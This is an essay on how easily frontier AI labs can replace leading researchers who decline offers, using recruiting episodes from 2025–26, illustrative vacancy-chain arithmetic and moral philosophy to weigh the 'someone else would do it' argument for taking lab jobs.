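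This evidence suggests that in the summer of 2026 AI systems were adding far more labour than taste, which would make leading researchers harder to replace relative to other staff. This may soon change. The TASTE results leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than any model in the test.

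## Who fills the place when a leading researcher declines an offer?

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to buy Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly for about $1 billion, but she refused, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Meta then approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to a Wall Street Journal account in NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer*. Wired put the offers at $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years, and at first nobody accepted, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025).

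Meta disputes some of this, saying it made offers "only to a handful of people" at the start-up. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Taps Thinking Machines Co-Founder to Boost AI Expertise*, it also called the description of its largest offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". That offer, to the co-founder Andrew Tulloch, was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. The staff may have turned down less than the headlines suggested, but they still declined to join Meta.

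Meta hired other people instead. Axios reported at the time that Zuckerberg was having more success recruiting from OpenAI and from Apple, whose models had fallen behind. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, for example, left OpenAI for Meta in July 2025, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab, Snags Founding Engineers* (2026). Ilya Sutskever reportedly turned Zuckerberg down too, but Meta recruited Daniel Gross, his co-founder at Safe Superintelligence.

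Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that Meta "had to go quite far down their list". If he was right, the people Meta hired were much weaker than its first choices. But nobody outside Meta has seen the list, and Altman wanted his remaining staff to believe that the best people had stayed. He was talking about OpenAI's staff, and he said it before Meta made most of its hires from Thinking Machines, so those hires don't contradict him, although The Next Web argues that they do.

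Meta also kept trying to recruit Tulloch. In October 2025 he changed his mind and joined, for what a Thinking Machines spokesperson called personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. 杨 (2026) notes in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* that Tulloch joined for an undisclosed amount. The $1.5 billion that some accounts give as his pay is the offer he had refused. By April 2026 at least seven members of Thinking Machines' founding team had gone to Meta.

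| Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, October 2025 | Left Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, January 2026 | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, January 2026 | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz and Lia Guy | OpenAI, January 2026 | None reported |
| Joshua Gross | Meta, March 2026 | None reported |
| Devendra Chaplot | xAI, March 2026 | None reported |
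| Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang | Meta, by April 2026 | None reported |
| Jolene Parish | OpenAI, by April 2026 | None reported |

Nobody has published a full list of the researchers who refused Meta's offers in 2025, so we can't tell how many of its later hires had previously said no. At least one had: Tulloch, who eventually filled the place he had declined.

*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) suggests why a young lab struggles to keep people who once refused to leave. It can't match the cash that large labs pay, its stock is riskier, and it may not get enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and suggested that OpenAI had also seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising.

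Researchers who accepted offers didn't stay long either. Tulloch left Meta after about 11 months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed his departure until the company launched its new Muse models and assistant. His reasons for leaving are unclear. Zoph's second spell at OpenAI lasted about seven months. CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* mentions his move to Google. Metz left OpenAI the same month and joined Meta, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. A researcher who accepts an offer may therefore stay only a year or two, and the lab may soon have to fill the place again.

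Thinking Machines also hired new people and had grown to around 130 employees by April 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, had come from Meta.

### How many people could do the job?

Journalists and recruiters often estimate, on weak evidence, that a few hundred people could do such work. Mealha writes that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier AI systems at scale, but gives no source or method. The estimate that 200 people in China could lead a large training run comes from a remark by one headhunter, whom 智能涌现 calls York. A ByteDance recruiter told the same outlet that the company's list had a few hundred names when it began to pursue core researchers in 2024.

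The two Chinese figures support each other less than they seem to. ByteDance's list shows whom one company wanted to hire. It could include people who had never led a training run and leave out others the company didn't know about. And headhunters benefit when clients believe candidates are rare.

Another headhunter said a search on a recruitment site turns up thousands of ordinary programmers but fewer than ten people who work on large models, and sometimes fewer than five. This is poor evidence of scarcity, because researchers in demand don't need to advertise themselves. Recruiters look for them in the author lists of conference papers and among the contributors to public software. When some headhunters began using AI to read the papers and write flattering emails, so many others copied them that researchers stopped replying.

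The estimates also cover only people who have already done the work, leaving out others who could do it. Only a few companies have enough chips for a large training run, and each lets only a few people direct one. In 2024, Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had experience coordinating more than 4,000 chips, when few people in China had worked with even 1,000. Recruiters now look for people who have used 10,000. The number of experienced people grows as companies buy more chips and run more experiments.

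Many capable researchers may never have had the chance to lead. Headhunters working for Chinese companies tell researchers at OpenAI that they could stay and be one of several hundred top people, or come to China and run the whole operation. We shouldn't take the number in a sales pitch literally, but Tencent did put star researchers from Silicon Valley, including Yao Shunyu, directly in charge of teams. If OpenAI has even 50 people who could direct a large training run and only ten who do, it can fill a leading post from its own staff.

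A person capable of filling the place may not be available. One ByteDance researcher who regularly gets calls from a competitor turned down a senior post because it combined two jobs that he thought each needed a specialist. Suppose 300 people in the world could direct a training run, one in ten of them would consider moving this year, and a third of those have the right speciality. The lab then has ten candidates, and it may be competing with four other labs for them. Its second choice can be much weaker than its first, even though there are far more capable people than jobs.

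### Where replacements come from

Promotion is usually the fastest way to fill a place. OpenAI filled its top research posts this way in 2024, and ByteDance keeps spare teams in some areas for the same purpose. According to a headhunter, ByteDance also recruits steadily, even when it isn't short of people, so it has staff to promote when someone leaves or declines an offer.

Promotion works less well if nobody inside the company has done the job. Zhu Wenjia, who used to lead ByteDance's model group, was an experienced engineer, but he had worked on search, advertising and recommendations and had never trained a large language model. In 2025 ByteDance brought in Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. People in the industry thought Wu was the better choice.

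Hiring from a competitor takes weeks or months. OpenAI said that its rehiring of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had been "in the works for several weeks". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu to join. Hiring from Google DeepMind can take longer because, The Next Web reports, it enforces clauses that keep departing staff on full pay but bar them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months.

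Someone else is usually willing to move. The same article reports that 67% of researchers stay at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind, but doesn't say over what period. An insider at a large Chinese company said the company was copying the structure of ByteDance's data operation and hiring for each post in turn, at double the pay. But a person hired from a rival was already working at a frontier lab, so the move doesn't add anyone to the field as a whole.

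New graduates add to the number of people at frontier labs, and students who have nearly finished respond to pay within months. One student, who earns 5,000 yuan (about $700) a day as an intern at a Chinese company, told 智能涌现 that he wanted to graduate this year, after his manager mentioned 3 million yuan for a permanent job. He will start full-time work sooner because of the pay, though he would have done so eventually anyway.

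Producing more graduates takes much longer, because someone who starts a doctorate in response to today's pay will need several years to finish it. Meanwhile, companies compete for current students. Two start-ups in Shanghai wanted the same doctoral candidate, and the one that hired him offered him a teaching post at a local university.

A graduate can write code and run small experiments straight away, but learns to direct a large run mainly by working on earlier ones. Many young researchers know this, so they choose start-ups such as Moonshot AI or DeepSeek over better-known companies because they expect to work on the central part of a leading model. A run can last months and a beginner probably has to see several, so learning to direct one is likely to take at least two years. Few people can learn at once because a lab has enough compute for only a limited number of large runs.

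A lab can therefore fill a place within months, but the field needs years to produce another leading researcher.

### The vacancy chain in numbers

Chintala's appointment at Thinking Machines is part of a vacancy chain. He replaced Zoph, who had gone to OpenAI, and had left a job at Meta. Such a chain ends only when a lab hires someone from outside the frontier labs or decides not to fill the job.

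The person who enters at the end is the marginal hire, the least productive person frontier labs as a group still choose to employ. Suppose this person contributes one unit of research a year. Anna, who has an offer from Lab X, would contribute 4 units, and Ben, the next-best candidate, would contribute 3.5. The frontier labs together employ 5,000 researchers who average 1.3 units each, for a total of 6,500. These numbers are invented, although survey estimates of research taste also put the best researchers at three or four times the median.

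Anna, a leading researcher, declines an offer from Lab X and stays out of frontier AI. Lab X hires Ben from Lab Y instead, Lab Y replaces him with someone slightly weaker from Lab Z, and so on. If each replacement is half a unit worse than the person they replace, the chain has six steps.

| Employer | Does without | Gets instead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | Anna (4) | Ben (3.5) | 0.5 |
| Lab Y | Ben (3.5) | A researcher from Lab Z (3) | 0.5 |
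| Lab Z and the three employers after it | Researchers at 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 | Researchers at 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 | 2 |
| The whole field | Anna (4) | The marginal hire (1) | 3 |

We don't need to know the route to work out the total, because everyone between Anna and the marginal hire still works in the field and cancels out:

(4 − 3.5) + (3.5 − 3) + … + (1.5 − 1) = 4 − 1 = 3.

Lab X loses only an eighth of what Anna would have contributed, so its managers could honestly tell her that they had replaced her. But the field as a whole loses three-quarters of it, mostly at labs that never made her an offer, which together lose five times as much as X.

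Until the marginal hire arrives at the end of the chain, nobody makes up for any of Anna's work, so the field loses 4 units a year, slightly more than it does afterwards. If Ben has to sit out six months because of a contract like Google DeepMind's, the field loses another 1.75 units of his work, more than half of what it loses from Anna's refusal in a normal year.

If Anna declines X because she prefers another frontier lab, X still loses 0.5. The field loses something only if she is less productive there than she would have been at X, for example because the lab she chose has fewer chips. The Thinking Machines staff who turned Meta down in 2025 stayed at a company that was building its own models, so their refusals probably made little difference to the field.

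### From units to hours

A loss of 3 units out of 6,500 is 0.046% of the field's research. Since part of progress comes from growth in compute, suppose that progress responds only half as strongly as research input. Anna's refusal then slows it by 0.023%:

3 / 6,500 × 0.5 × 8,760 hours = about 2 hours a year.

Progress that would have taken a year takes a year and two hours.

Someone who thinks a few people make nearly all the important decisions would calculate differently. Suppose 100 people produce half of all AI progress, in equal shares. Anna is one of them, and nobody takes her place. She accounts for 0.5% of progress, so without her a year's progress takes nearly two days longer.

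The second estimate is about 22 times the first because of three differences in assumptions, whose effects multiply. Anna's share of the total is about 8 times as large (0.5% instead of 0.06%). That share is of progress itself, so it isn't halved, which doubles the result. No marginal hire enters, which raises the loss by a third, from 3 units to 4.

So for someone as far above the marginal hire as Anna, it hardly matters to the field whether anyone enters at the end of the chain. If nobody did, the first estimate would rise only from 2 hours to 2.7. The share of the field's progress that depends on each of its best people matters most.

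For 100 people out of 5,000 to produce half of all progress, each would need to contribute 49 times as much as each of the others. That is far more than the survey estimates suggest. It is possible if we credit the people who direct large training runs with everything their decisions affect, including the work of hundreds of colleagues and the use of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

But much of that influence comes with the job. If Anna declines to direct a training run, whoever directs it instead will have the same colleagues and the same chips. If her successor's decisions are 90% as good, progress falls by a tenth of 0.5%, or about four hours a year, plus the smaller losses further down the chain. The loss reaches nearly two days only if Anna's job accounts for 0.5% of progress and the work doesn't happen without her.

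The evidence from the labs doesn't settle how good successors are. Meta's experience is compatible with either estimate, because nobody knows what Tulloch would have done there if he had accepted in the summer instead of October. The two-hour estimate also spreads a researcher's contribution evenly over time, which poorly describes someone who makes one important discovery. In that case, the delay depends on how far ahead of others she was, and it could be months if no other lab was close.

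### A strong engineer

For most staff at a frontier lab, a replacement makes up for much more of the loss. Suppose a strong but ordinary engineer would contribute 1.5 units a year, the next-best candidate 1.45, and the marginal hire again 1. If the engineer declines, the lab loses 0.05 units and the field loses 0.5. By the same calculation as before, the delay is about 20 minutes a year.

When the engineer declines, the lab loses a tenth as much as it did when Anna declined, and the field loses a sixth as much. The marginal hire makes up for two-thirds of the engineer's contribution, compared with a quarter of Anna's. So the friend who says someone else would do the job about as well is much closer to the truth about an engineer than about Anna.

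Some evidence suggests that candidates for ordinary jobs are easier to find. Axios described a weak market in 2025 for software workers below the top, and said recent graduates feared that entry-level jobs were disappearing. But Chinese companies have sharply raised pay even for ordinary researchers working on AI models, so we shouldn't rely too much on the comparison. If labs are also short of good engineers, the next-best candidate may be further behind than we assumed for these numbers, or the job may stay empty for months.

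### Fifty refusals at once

If fifty people like Anna refused to work at any frontier lab, the field would lose 50 × 3 = 150 units, or 2.3% of its research, and a year's progress would take about four days longer. If fifty ordinary engineers refused, the field would lose 25 units and a year's progress would take about 17 hours longer. If the fifty were among the 100 people who produce half of progress, and nobody replaced them, progress would slow by a quarter. A year's progress would then take about four months longer, because work done at three-quarters of the speed takes a third more time.

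The field loses about fifty times as much from fifty refusals as from one, at least under the first set of assumptions. An individual lab loses much more than fifty times as much, because it can no longer pass most of the loss on to its rivals.

Suppose the field consists of five labs, and ten of each lab's first choices decline. If only one person had declined, Lab X could have hired Ben at 3.5 units, a loss of half a unit. With fifty people missing, the labs are all looking for replacements at once, and the best they can find average 2.5 units, so each lab loses 15 units in those ten jobs. Most of the replacements come from other jobs at the same five labs, and when marginal hires fill those jobs, each lab loses another 15 units. Each lab's total loss is 30 units, six times the 5 units it would lose from ten separate refusals at half a unit each.

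The labs could promote staff at once and fill the vacated junior posts within months, perhaps with people slightly worse than the usual marginal hire. Universities and the labs' own training would take years to make up for the loss of fifty leading researchers. Raising pay might reduce the loss sooner, as Meta's experience with Tulloch suggests. If ten of the fifty accepted a better offer a few months later, the field's yearly loss would fall from 150 units to 120.

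## Is "someone else would do it" a good reason to take the job?

Even if a lab can quickly find someone else, a researcher who thinks a job is harmful still has to decide whether she should do it herself. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes used the argument that someone else would do the work as a partial defence of taking such jobs. It now considers that defence weak, at least for frontier labs.

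The answer depends on the kind of work. Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful, for example by training larger models or finding better algorithms. Safety work is meant to stop models from causing harm, for example by testing them for dangerous behaviour or protecting them from theft. Some research does both.

### Advice for and against joining

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts, including one on whether to consider jobs that advance capabilities. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, security and policy are among the best ways to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, even at a lab that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, including sales and fundraising, unless they greatly trust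 the lab's leaders.

The review gives three replies to someone who says that another applicant would do the harm anyway. The first is that a job offer is evidence that she would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. This is true, but she may be only slightly better. The second is that high pay and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra recruit adds to the total work done. A lab might pay highly for someone only 1% better than the next candidate, but the conclusion fits the vacancy chain, in which the field lost three-quarters of Anna's contribution even though her lab had replaced her.

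The third reply is that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. This difficulty is a good reason not to use replaceability as an excuse for taking the job, but it is also a reason not to be confident that one refusal would achieve much.

The organisation also runs a job board that includes jobs at the labs. A staff member wrote on a forum that the board would not list a job it considered net harmful in the hope that a reader would do less harm than someone else, because that would be "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He said it also would not list a job that people had to do badly in order to do good. It might list a job in which the average recruit would do harm but the board's readers would do good, though he couldn't think of an example. A critic complained that the board had listed engineering and IT support jobs that mainly helped the labs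 grow.

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), Joe Rogero tells software engineers never to work at frontier AI labs. He argues that someone who thinks "better me than the alternative" assumes that she won't advance capabilities more than another engineer would, that she will improve safety, and that she couldn't do more good by working on policy. He accepts that the first assumption may be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job.

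Rogero's advice covers safety jobs too, because he thinks most safety research at the labs helps them build more powerful models without solving the hardest problems. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours agrees that the method probably sped up the field, but guesses that much safety research reduces risk on balance. They disagree about what safety research achieves, so knowing who would replace a safety researcher wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

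A commenter on another forum rejected Rogero's first assumption for people at the very top. The commenter wrote that researchers who push the frontier forward are "not fungible" because the best and second-best candidates for such jobs are often very different, but gave no evidence for this. The best and second-best of a thousand researchers differ by only about 9% on the AI Futures model's curve.

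### What researchers say about their own choices

Looking back on his career, Geoffrey Hinton used the excuse that somebody else would have done his work. People who have recently explained their decision to join a lab tend to emphasise what they could contribute.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he left a large grant-making organisation in 2025 to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He thought his background suited him especially well to this work, so his case for joining depends on his being hard to replace. He also thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future.

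Carlsmith does use a replaceability argument, but he applies it to companies. He thinks that, given what we know now, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that someone else may build it otherwise. He adds that people can use this justification badly, for example if they mainly want to be part of the action. He also supports preventing everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and the justification would no longer apply if governments or companies could do that.

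Carlsmith also prefers the current world to one without Anthropic, but notes that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Without Anthropic, the field would move almost as fast if most of them would be working for OpenAI or Google, but more slowly if many would have stayed out of frontier AI. One reader replied that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and thought Carlsmith could do more good by working towards an international treaty.

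Other people who joined give similar reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Carlsmith's old employer and then joined Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that he thinks humanity is handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, but that a frontier company can reduce the risk. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written shortly before its author joined a safety team at a frontier lab, begins with the advantage of seeing how labs actually develop AI.

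These are public explanations by people who had already decided to join, so they may leave out money and status. Most are also about safety work. A capabilities researcher who thinks her work is harmful has more need of the excuse that someone else would do it, but she also has less reason to publish it.

In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" safety team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its compute but reportedly did not provide it. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team. Other staff may have continued some of the work, but the company did not simply replace the people who left. By contrast, a lab that needs someone to direct its next training run will almost certainly appoint somebody, so "someone else would do it" may be less true of safety jobs than of capabilities jobs.

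### Consistency

If a researcher would use the same rare skill for good and harm at a lab, she can't consistently claim that it would let her do unusual good but that someone else would do any harm equally well.

MacAskill comes close to this mistake. In his charity example, the replacement is slightly less effective, because a charity with good hiring criteria picks the better worker. He sees no reason to think that Sophie, a graduate considering a job at a petrochemical company, would cause more carbon emissions than her replacement. But if the company also hires well, it has probably chosen the engineer who would help it produce more oil.

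MacAskill has a good reply, which is that the harm comes from Sophie's work and the good comes from her donations. She plans to give away much of her salary, while her replacement would earn the same and donate little. She is easy to replace as an engineer but not as a donor. Similarly, a researcher could be fairly replaceable at training models and still be one of very few people who would give away most of a $100 million pay package.

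This reply doesn't help someone who hopes to do good through capabilities research itself. If Anna would get 14% more from a lab's experiments than Ben, as in the earlier example, she has to count that 14% toward dangerous models as well as medical discoveries. MacAskill suggests that Sophie could work in a way that causes less harm. But if Anna deliberately does poor research, the lab will probably notice, and she will lose any influence she hoped to have.

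People considering safety work can make the opposite mistake and take credit for everything they do, even though someone else would have done most of it. But if the other candidates share a researcher's values, she may add more than the difference in quality between her work and the next candidate's. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that the next candidate is then free to do another useful job that might otherwise have gone unfilled.

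Suppose Anna would do 10 units of safety work in a lab job and Carl would do 9. If Anna takes the job, Carl goes to a government institute that had found nobody suitable, and does 6 units there. Together they do 16 units. If Anna leaves the field instead, Carl takes the lab job and does 9 units, while the institute's job stays empty. Anna therefore adds 7 units by taking the job rather than leaving the field, although she is only one unit better than Carl. The same reasoning raises the estimated harm of capabilities work, because the person she displaces there can go to another lab.

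### Keeping out someone more reckless

A worried researcher may think she should take a capabilities job because the next-best candidate would care less about safety. To test this, suppose the harm done in a job is the amount of progress the person makes multiplied by the risk that each unit of progress creates. Anna would contribute 4 units and Ben 3.5. She does less harm than Ben only if she makes each unit at least an eighth less risky:

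1 − 3.5 / 4 = 12.5%.

For the strong engineer in the earlier example, who would contribute 1.5 units against a replacement's 1.45, the threshold is only about 3%. So the argument seems to work best for people who are easy to replace. But an ordinary engineer has little say in how a lab trains, tests or releases its models, and may be unable to reduce the risk even by 3%. A leading researcher has more influence, but also adds more progress beyond what a replacement would, and so has to reduce the risk by more to make up for it.

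The calculation is still too favourable to Anna, because it covers only one job. If she takes it, Ben stays at Lab Y and is as careless there as he would have been at Lab X. The person she keeps out of the field is the marginal hire, who would have had almost no influence on safety. The field gains three units of progress, and the benefit to safety is that a more careful person holds one senior post.

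That exchange could be worthwhile if the person in the job decides whether to release a dangerous model, but it is much harder to justify if they only decide how to train the next model faster.

Rogero doubts that a newcomer could change a lab's direction, because she would have to gain a senior position, resist the views of those around her and then push the company to act against its financial interests. 80,000 Hours is slightly more hopeful. It thinks an employee can help to be an organisation's "conscience", especially at a small company, but that this shouldn't be a major reason to join. It also warns that colleagues, high pay and stock that takes years to vest can change a person's views or make it hard to leave. To guard against this, Carlsmith planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

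There is some evidence that careful people can influence other labs as well as their own. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to how dangerous its models became. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published similar policies within about a year. But Carlsmith notes that voluntary policies like these offer limited protection because companies can revise them. Writing such a policy is also safety work, which someone could do without helping to train a more powerful model.

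MacAskill's strongest example of a careful substitute is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have. He could do this because he was in charge, and he knew whose lives he was saving. A researcher hired for her exceptional productivity will rarely be in that position.

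### Does a delay of hours matter?

By the main estimate earlier, Anna's refusal delays AI progress by about two hours a year, which sounds too little to worry about. An expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours similarly noted that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more researcher would increase that number by only 1/6,000. The expert thought that a person worried about AI could do more for safety later by using what they learned in a capabilities job.

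This comparison treats a leading researcher as an average conference author. On the invented numbers behind the two-hour estimate, Anna would add about 1/2,200 to the field's research, even after allowing for the marginal hire. That is still a small fraction, but whether it matters depends on how much the field's research matters as a whole.

Suppose an extra year to prepare would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. Then a two-hour delay saves, on average,

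8 billion × 1% × 2 / 8,760 = about 18,000 lives.

If an extra year reduced the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, the same delay would save about 18 lives. The one-point figure is invented and could easily be a hundred times too high, but the calculation shows why someone who thinks the stakes are this large should not dismiss the delay as "only two hours".

Delay could also do harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-hour delay would mean about 1,400 more deaths. Some people who work on AI think these benefits outweigh the risks, and for them Anna's skill is a reason for her to take the job.

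Even someone mainly concerned about catastrophe can doubt that delay helps. 80,000 Hours points out that if research slows while companies keep making chips, later progress could be faster and more sudden, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. An unusually responsible lab might also reduce risk by moving faster, if that kept less cautious competitors from taking the lead. The survey expert's view depended on a similar belief, that faster progress today reduces safety relatively little.

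Whether a job speeds up progress also depends on the kind of work. In a review last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours considered larger training runs the most likely to bring powerful AI closer and expected less from the adjustments developers make after the main training. A month later, OpenAI previewed o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning at that later stage. A researcher can no longer assume that work done after the main training makes little difference to capabilities.

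People who favour joining a lab also rely on small effects. In a debate about Rogero's essay, one commenter wrote that it would be an incredible accomplishment for one person to raise a lab's odds of building safe superintelligence from 20% to 20.01%. If so, lowering those odds by the same amount would matter just as much.

Safety researchers can use the same arithmetic to check whether the good they do outweighs any acceleration they cause. If a year's delay reduces the risk by one percentage point, a safety researcher who accidentally speeds up the field by two hours a year raises the risk by about 1 in 440,000. She does good overall if her research lowers the risk by more than that. A capabilities researcher has no safety research to offset the acceleration, so she would have to reduce the risk in another way, for example through her donations or her influence on the lab.

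### One refusal among many

The philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote a well-known example about small contributions to a large harm. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, so no villager could notice what any single bandit has taken. The villagers are as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

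Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's harm as a share of the total. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) call this his Principle of Divisibility. Each bandit is responsible for 100 hundredths of a lunch, or one whole lunch.

The two-hour estimate already covers Anna's share of the delay that a group of refusals would cause. If fifty refusals delay the field about fifty times as much as one, the fact that others could also refuse gives her no additional reason to refuse.

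But some effects appear only when enough people act. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause harm although no one person's action seems to make a difference. The effect of threatening to quit a lab can also depend on how many people do it. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees threatened to leave, and he regained control of the company. One engineer's threat would probably have changed nothing, but the threat of a mass departure helped overturn the decision. Researchers could use the same power to demand more caution, though in this case the staff used it to bring Altman back.

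The best reply is that Anna controls only her own choice. If the others will join whatever she does, she would be wrong to take partial credit for a mass refusal that won't happen. But a leading researcher's choice is visible. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* warns that people who take a harmful job can make it more acceptable to others, especially if they are well known. If two similar researchers would follow Anna's example, her decision affects the field about three times as much as her own work does.

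Some philosophers go further and argue that when people reason in the same way, each should choose as if choosing for all. Carlsmith considers this argument for AI companies, which might all be better off if none raced. He objects that some competitors would race whatever the others did, so their choices aren't linked to those of a cautious company. Likewise, Anna's refusal won't lead researchers who aren't worried about AI to refuse too.

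A mass refusal would therefore consist mostly of worried people, leaving a staff that is less worried on average. Suppose a tenth of a lab's staff fear a catastrophe and all of them leave. The lab loses about a tenth of its labour, but everyone who might have objected to a dangerous release. This loss is serious if the people who leave do safety work, but much less so if they do capabilities work and have no say over releases.

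The replaceability argument can also hide harm that a whole profession causes. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre criticises MacAskill for relying on the argument, and quotes a Wall Street veteran's estimate that people who packaged mortgages for investors would have to donate more than they had ever earned to undo the damage. Each of them could have said that someone else would have taken the job. But if they all count their own share of the harm as almost zero for that reason, the shares don't add up to the damage they did together.

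### George the chemist

Someone can accept that she is fully replaceable and still think she should refuse the job. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue it with much more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should clearly accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because the job would require him to act against some of his deepest commitments.

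Glover (1975) noted that most of us are reluctant to take the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" seriously in some cases, but that it is very hard to rebut if we judge actions mainly by their consequences. We can reject it when the consequences favour it only if we care about who does a thing as well as whether it happens. 80,000 Hours relies partly on this idea in its advice about frontier labs, which says that, according to common sense, a person has a strong moral reason not to do harmful work herself, even if it would happen anyway.

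A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can reply that George is putting his conscience ahead of the people his more zealous replacement will help to kill. Williams didn't think integrity always decides the matter. In another example, Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway, and Williams agreed that Jim should probably do it. He objected that consequentialists treat the choice as too easy, as if Jim had nothing to be troubled about.

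MacAskill adds that integrity may not require refusing the job. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Karl Marx. The job served Engels's commitment to ending capitalism. For a researcher who opposes careless AI development, the answer similarly depends on what she is committed to. If she wants AI to be as safe as possible, taking a job that she expects to make it safer doesn't violate her integrity. If she is committed to not building dangerous systems herself, she has a reason to refuse, whatever anyone else would do.

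George's case also differs from a leading researcher's. His replacement would make more weapons than he would, so the consequences clearly favour accepting. But a frontier lab makes Anna an offer because it expects her to achieve more than the next person. If she thinks capabilities work is harmful, the consequences probably favour refusing too, unless her donations or influence would make up for the extra progress. If the job is safety work that she expects to reduce risk, they favour accepting.

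Many people would struggle to be sure of either the consequences or the ethics. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. The organisation advises against jobs that do serious direct harm, even if a person expects to do more good overall, and tells people to be especially suspicious of their estimates when they would gain money or status. Based on its reading of the philosophical literature, it suggests that the benefits may have to be about 100 times the harm to justify breaking an ordinary moral rule, or perhaps two to five times if the harm is only a side effect. These ratios are rough, but a researcher who expects to do slightly less harm than her replacement would fall well short of them.
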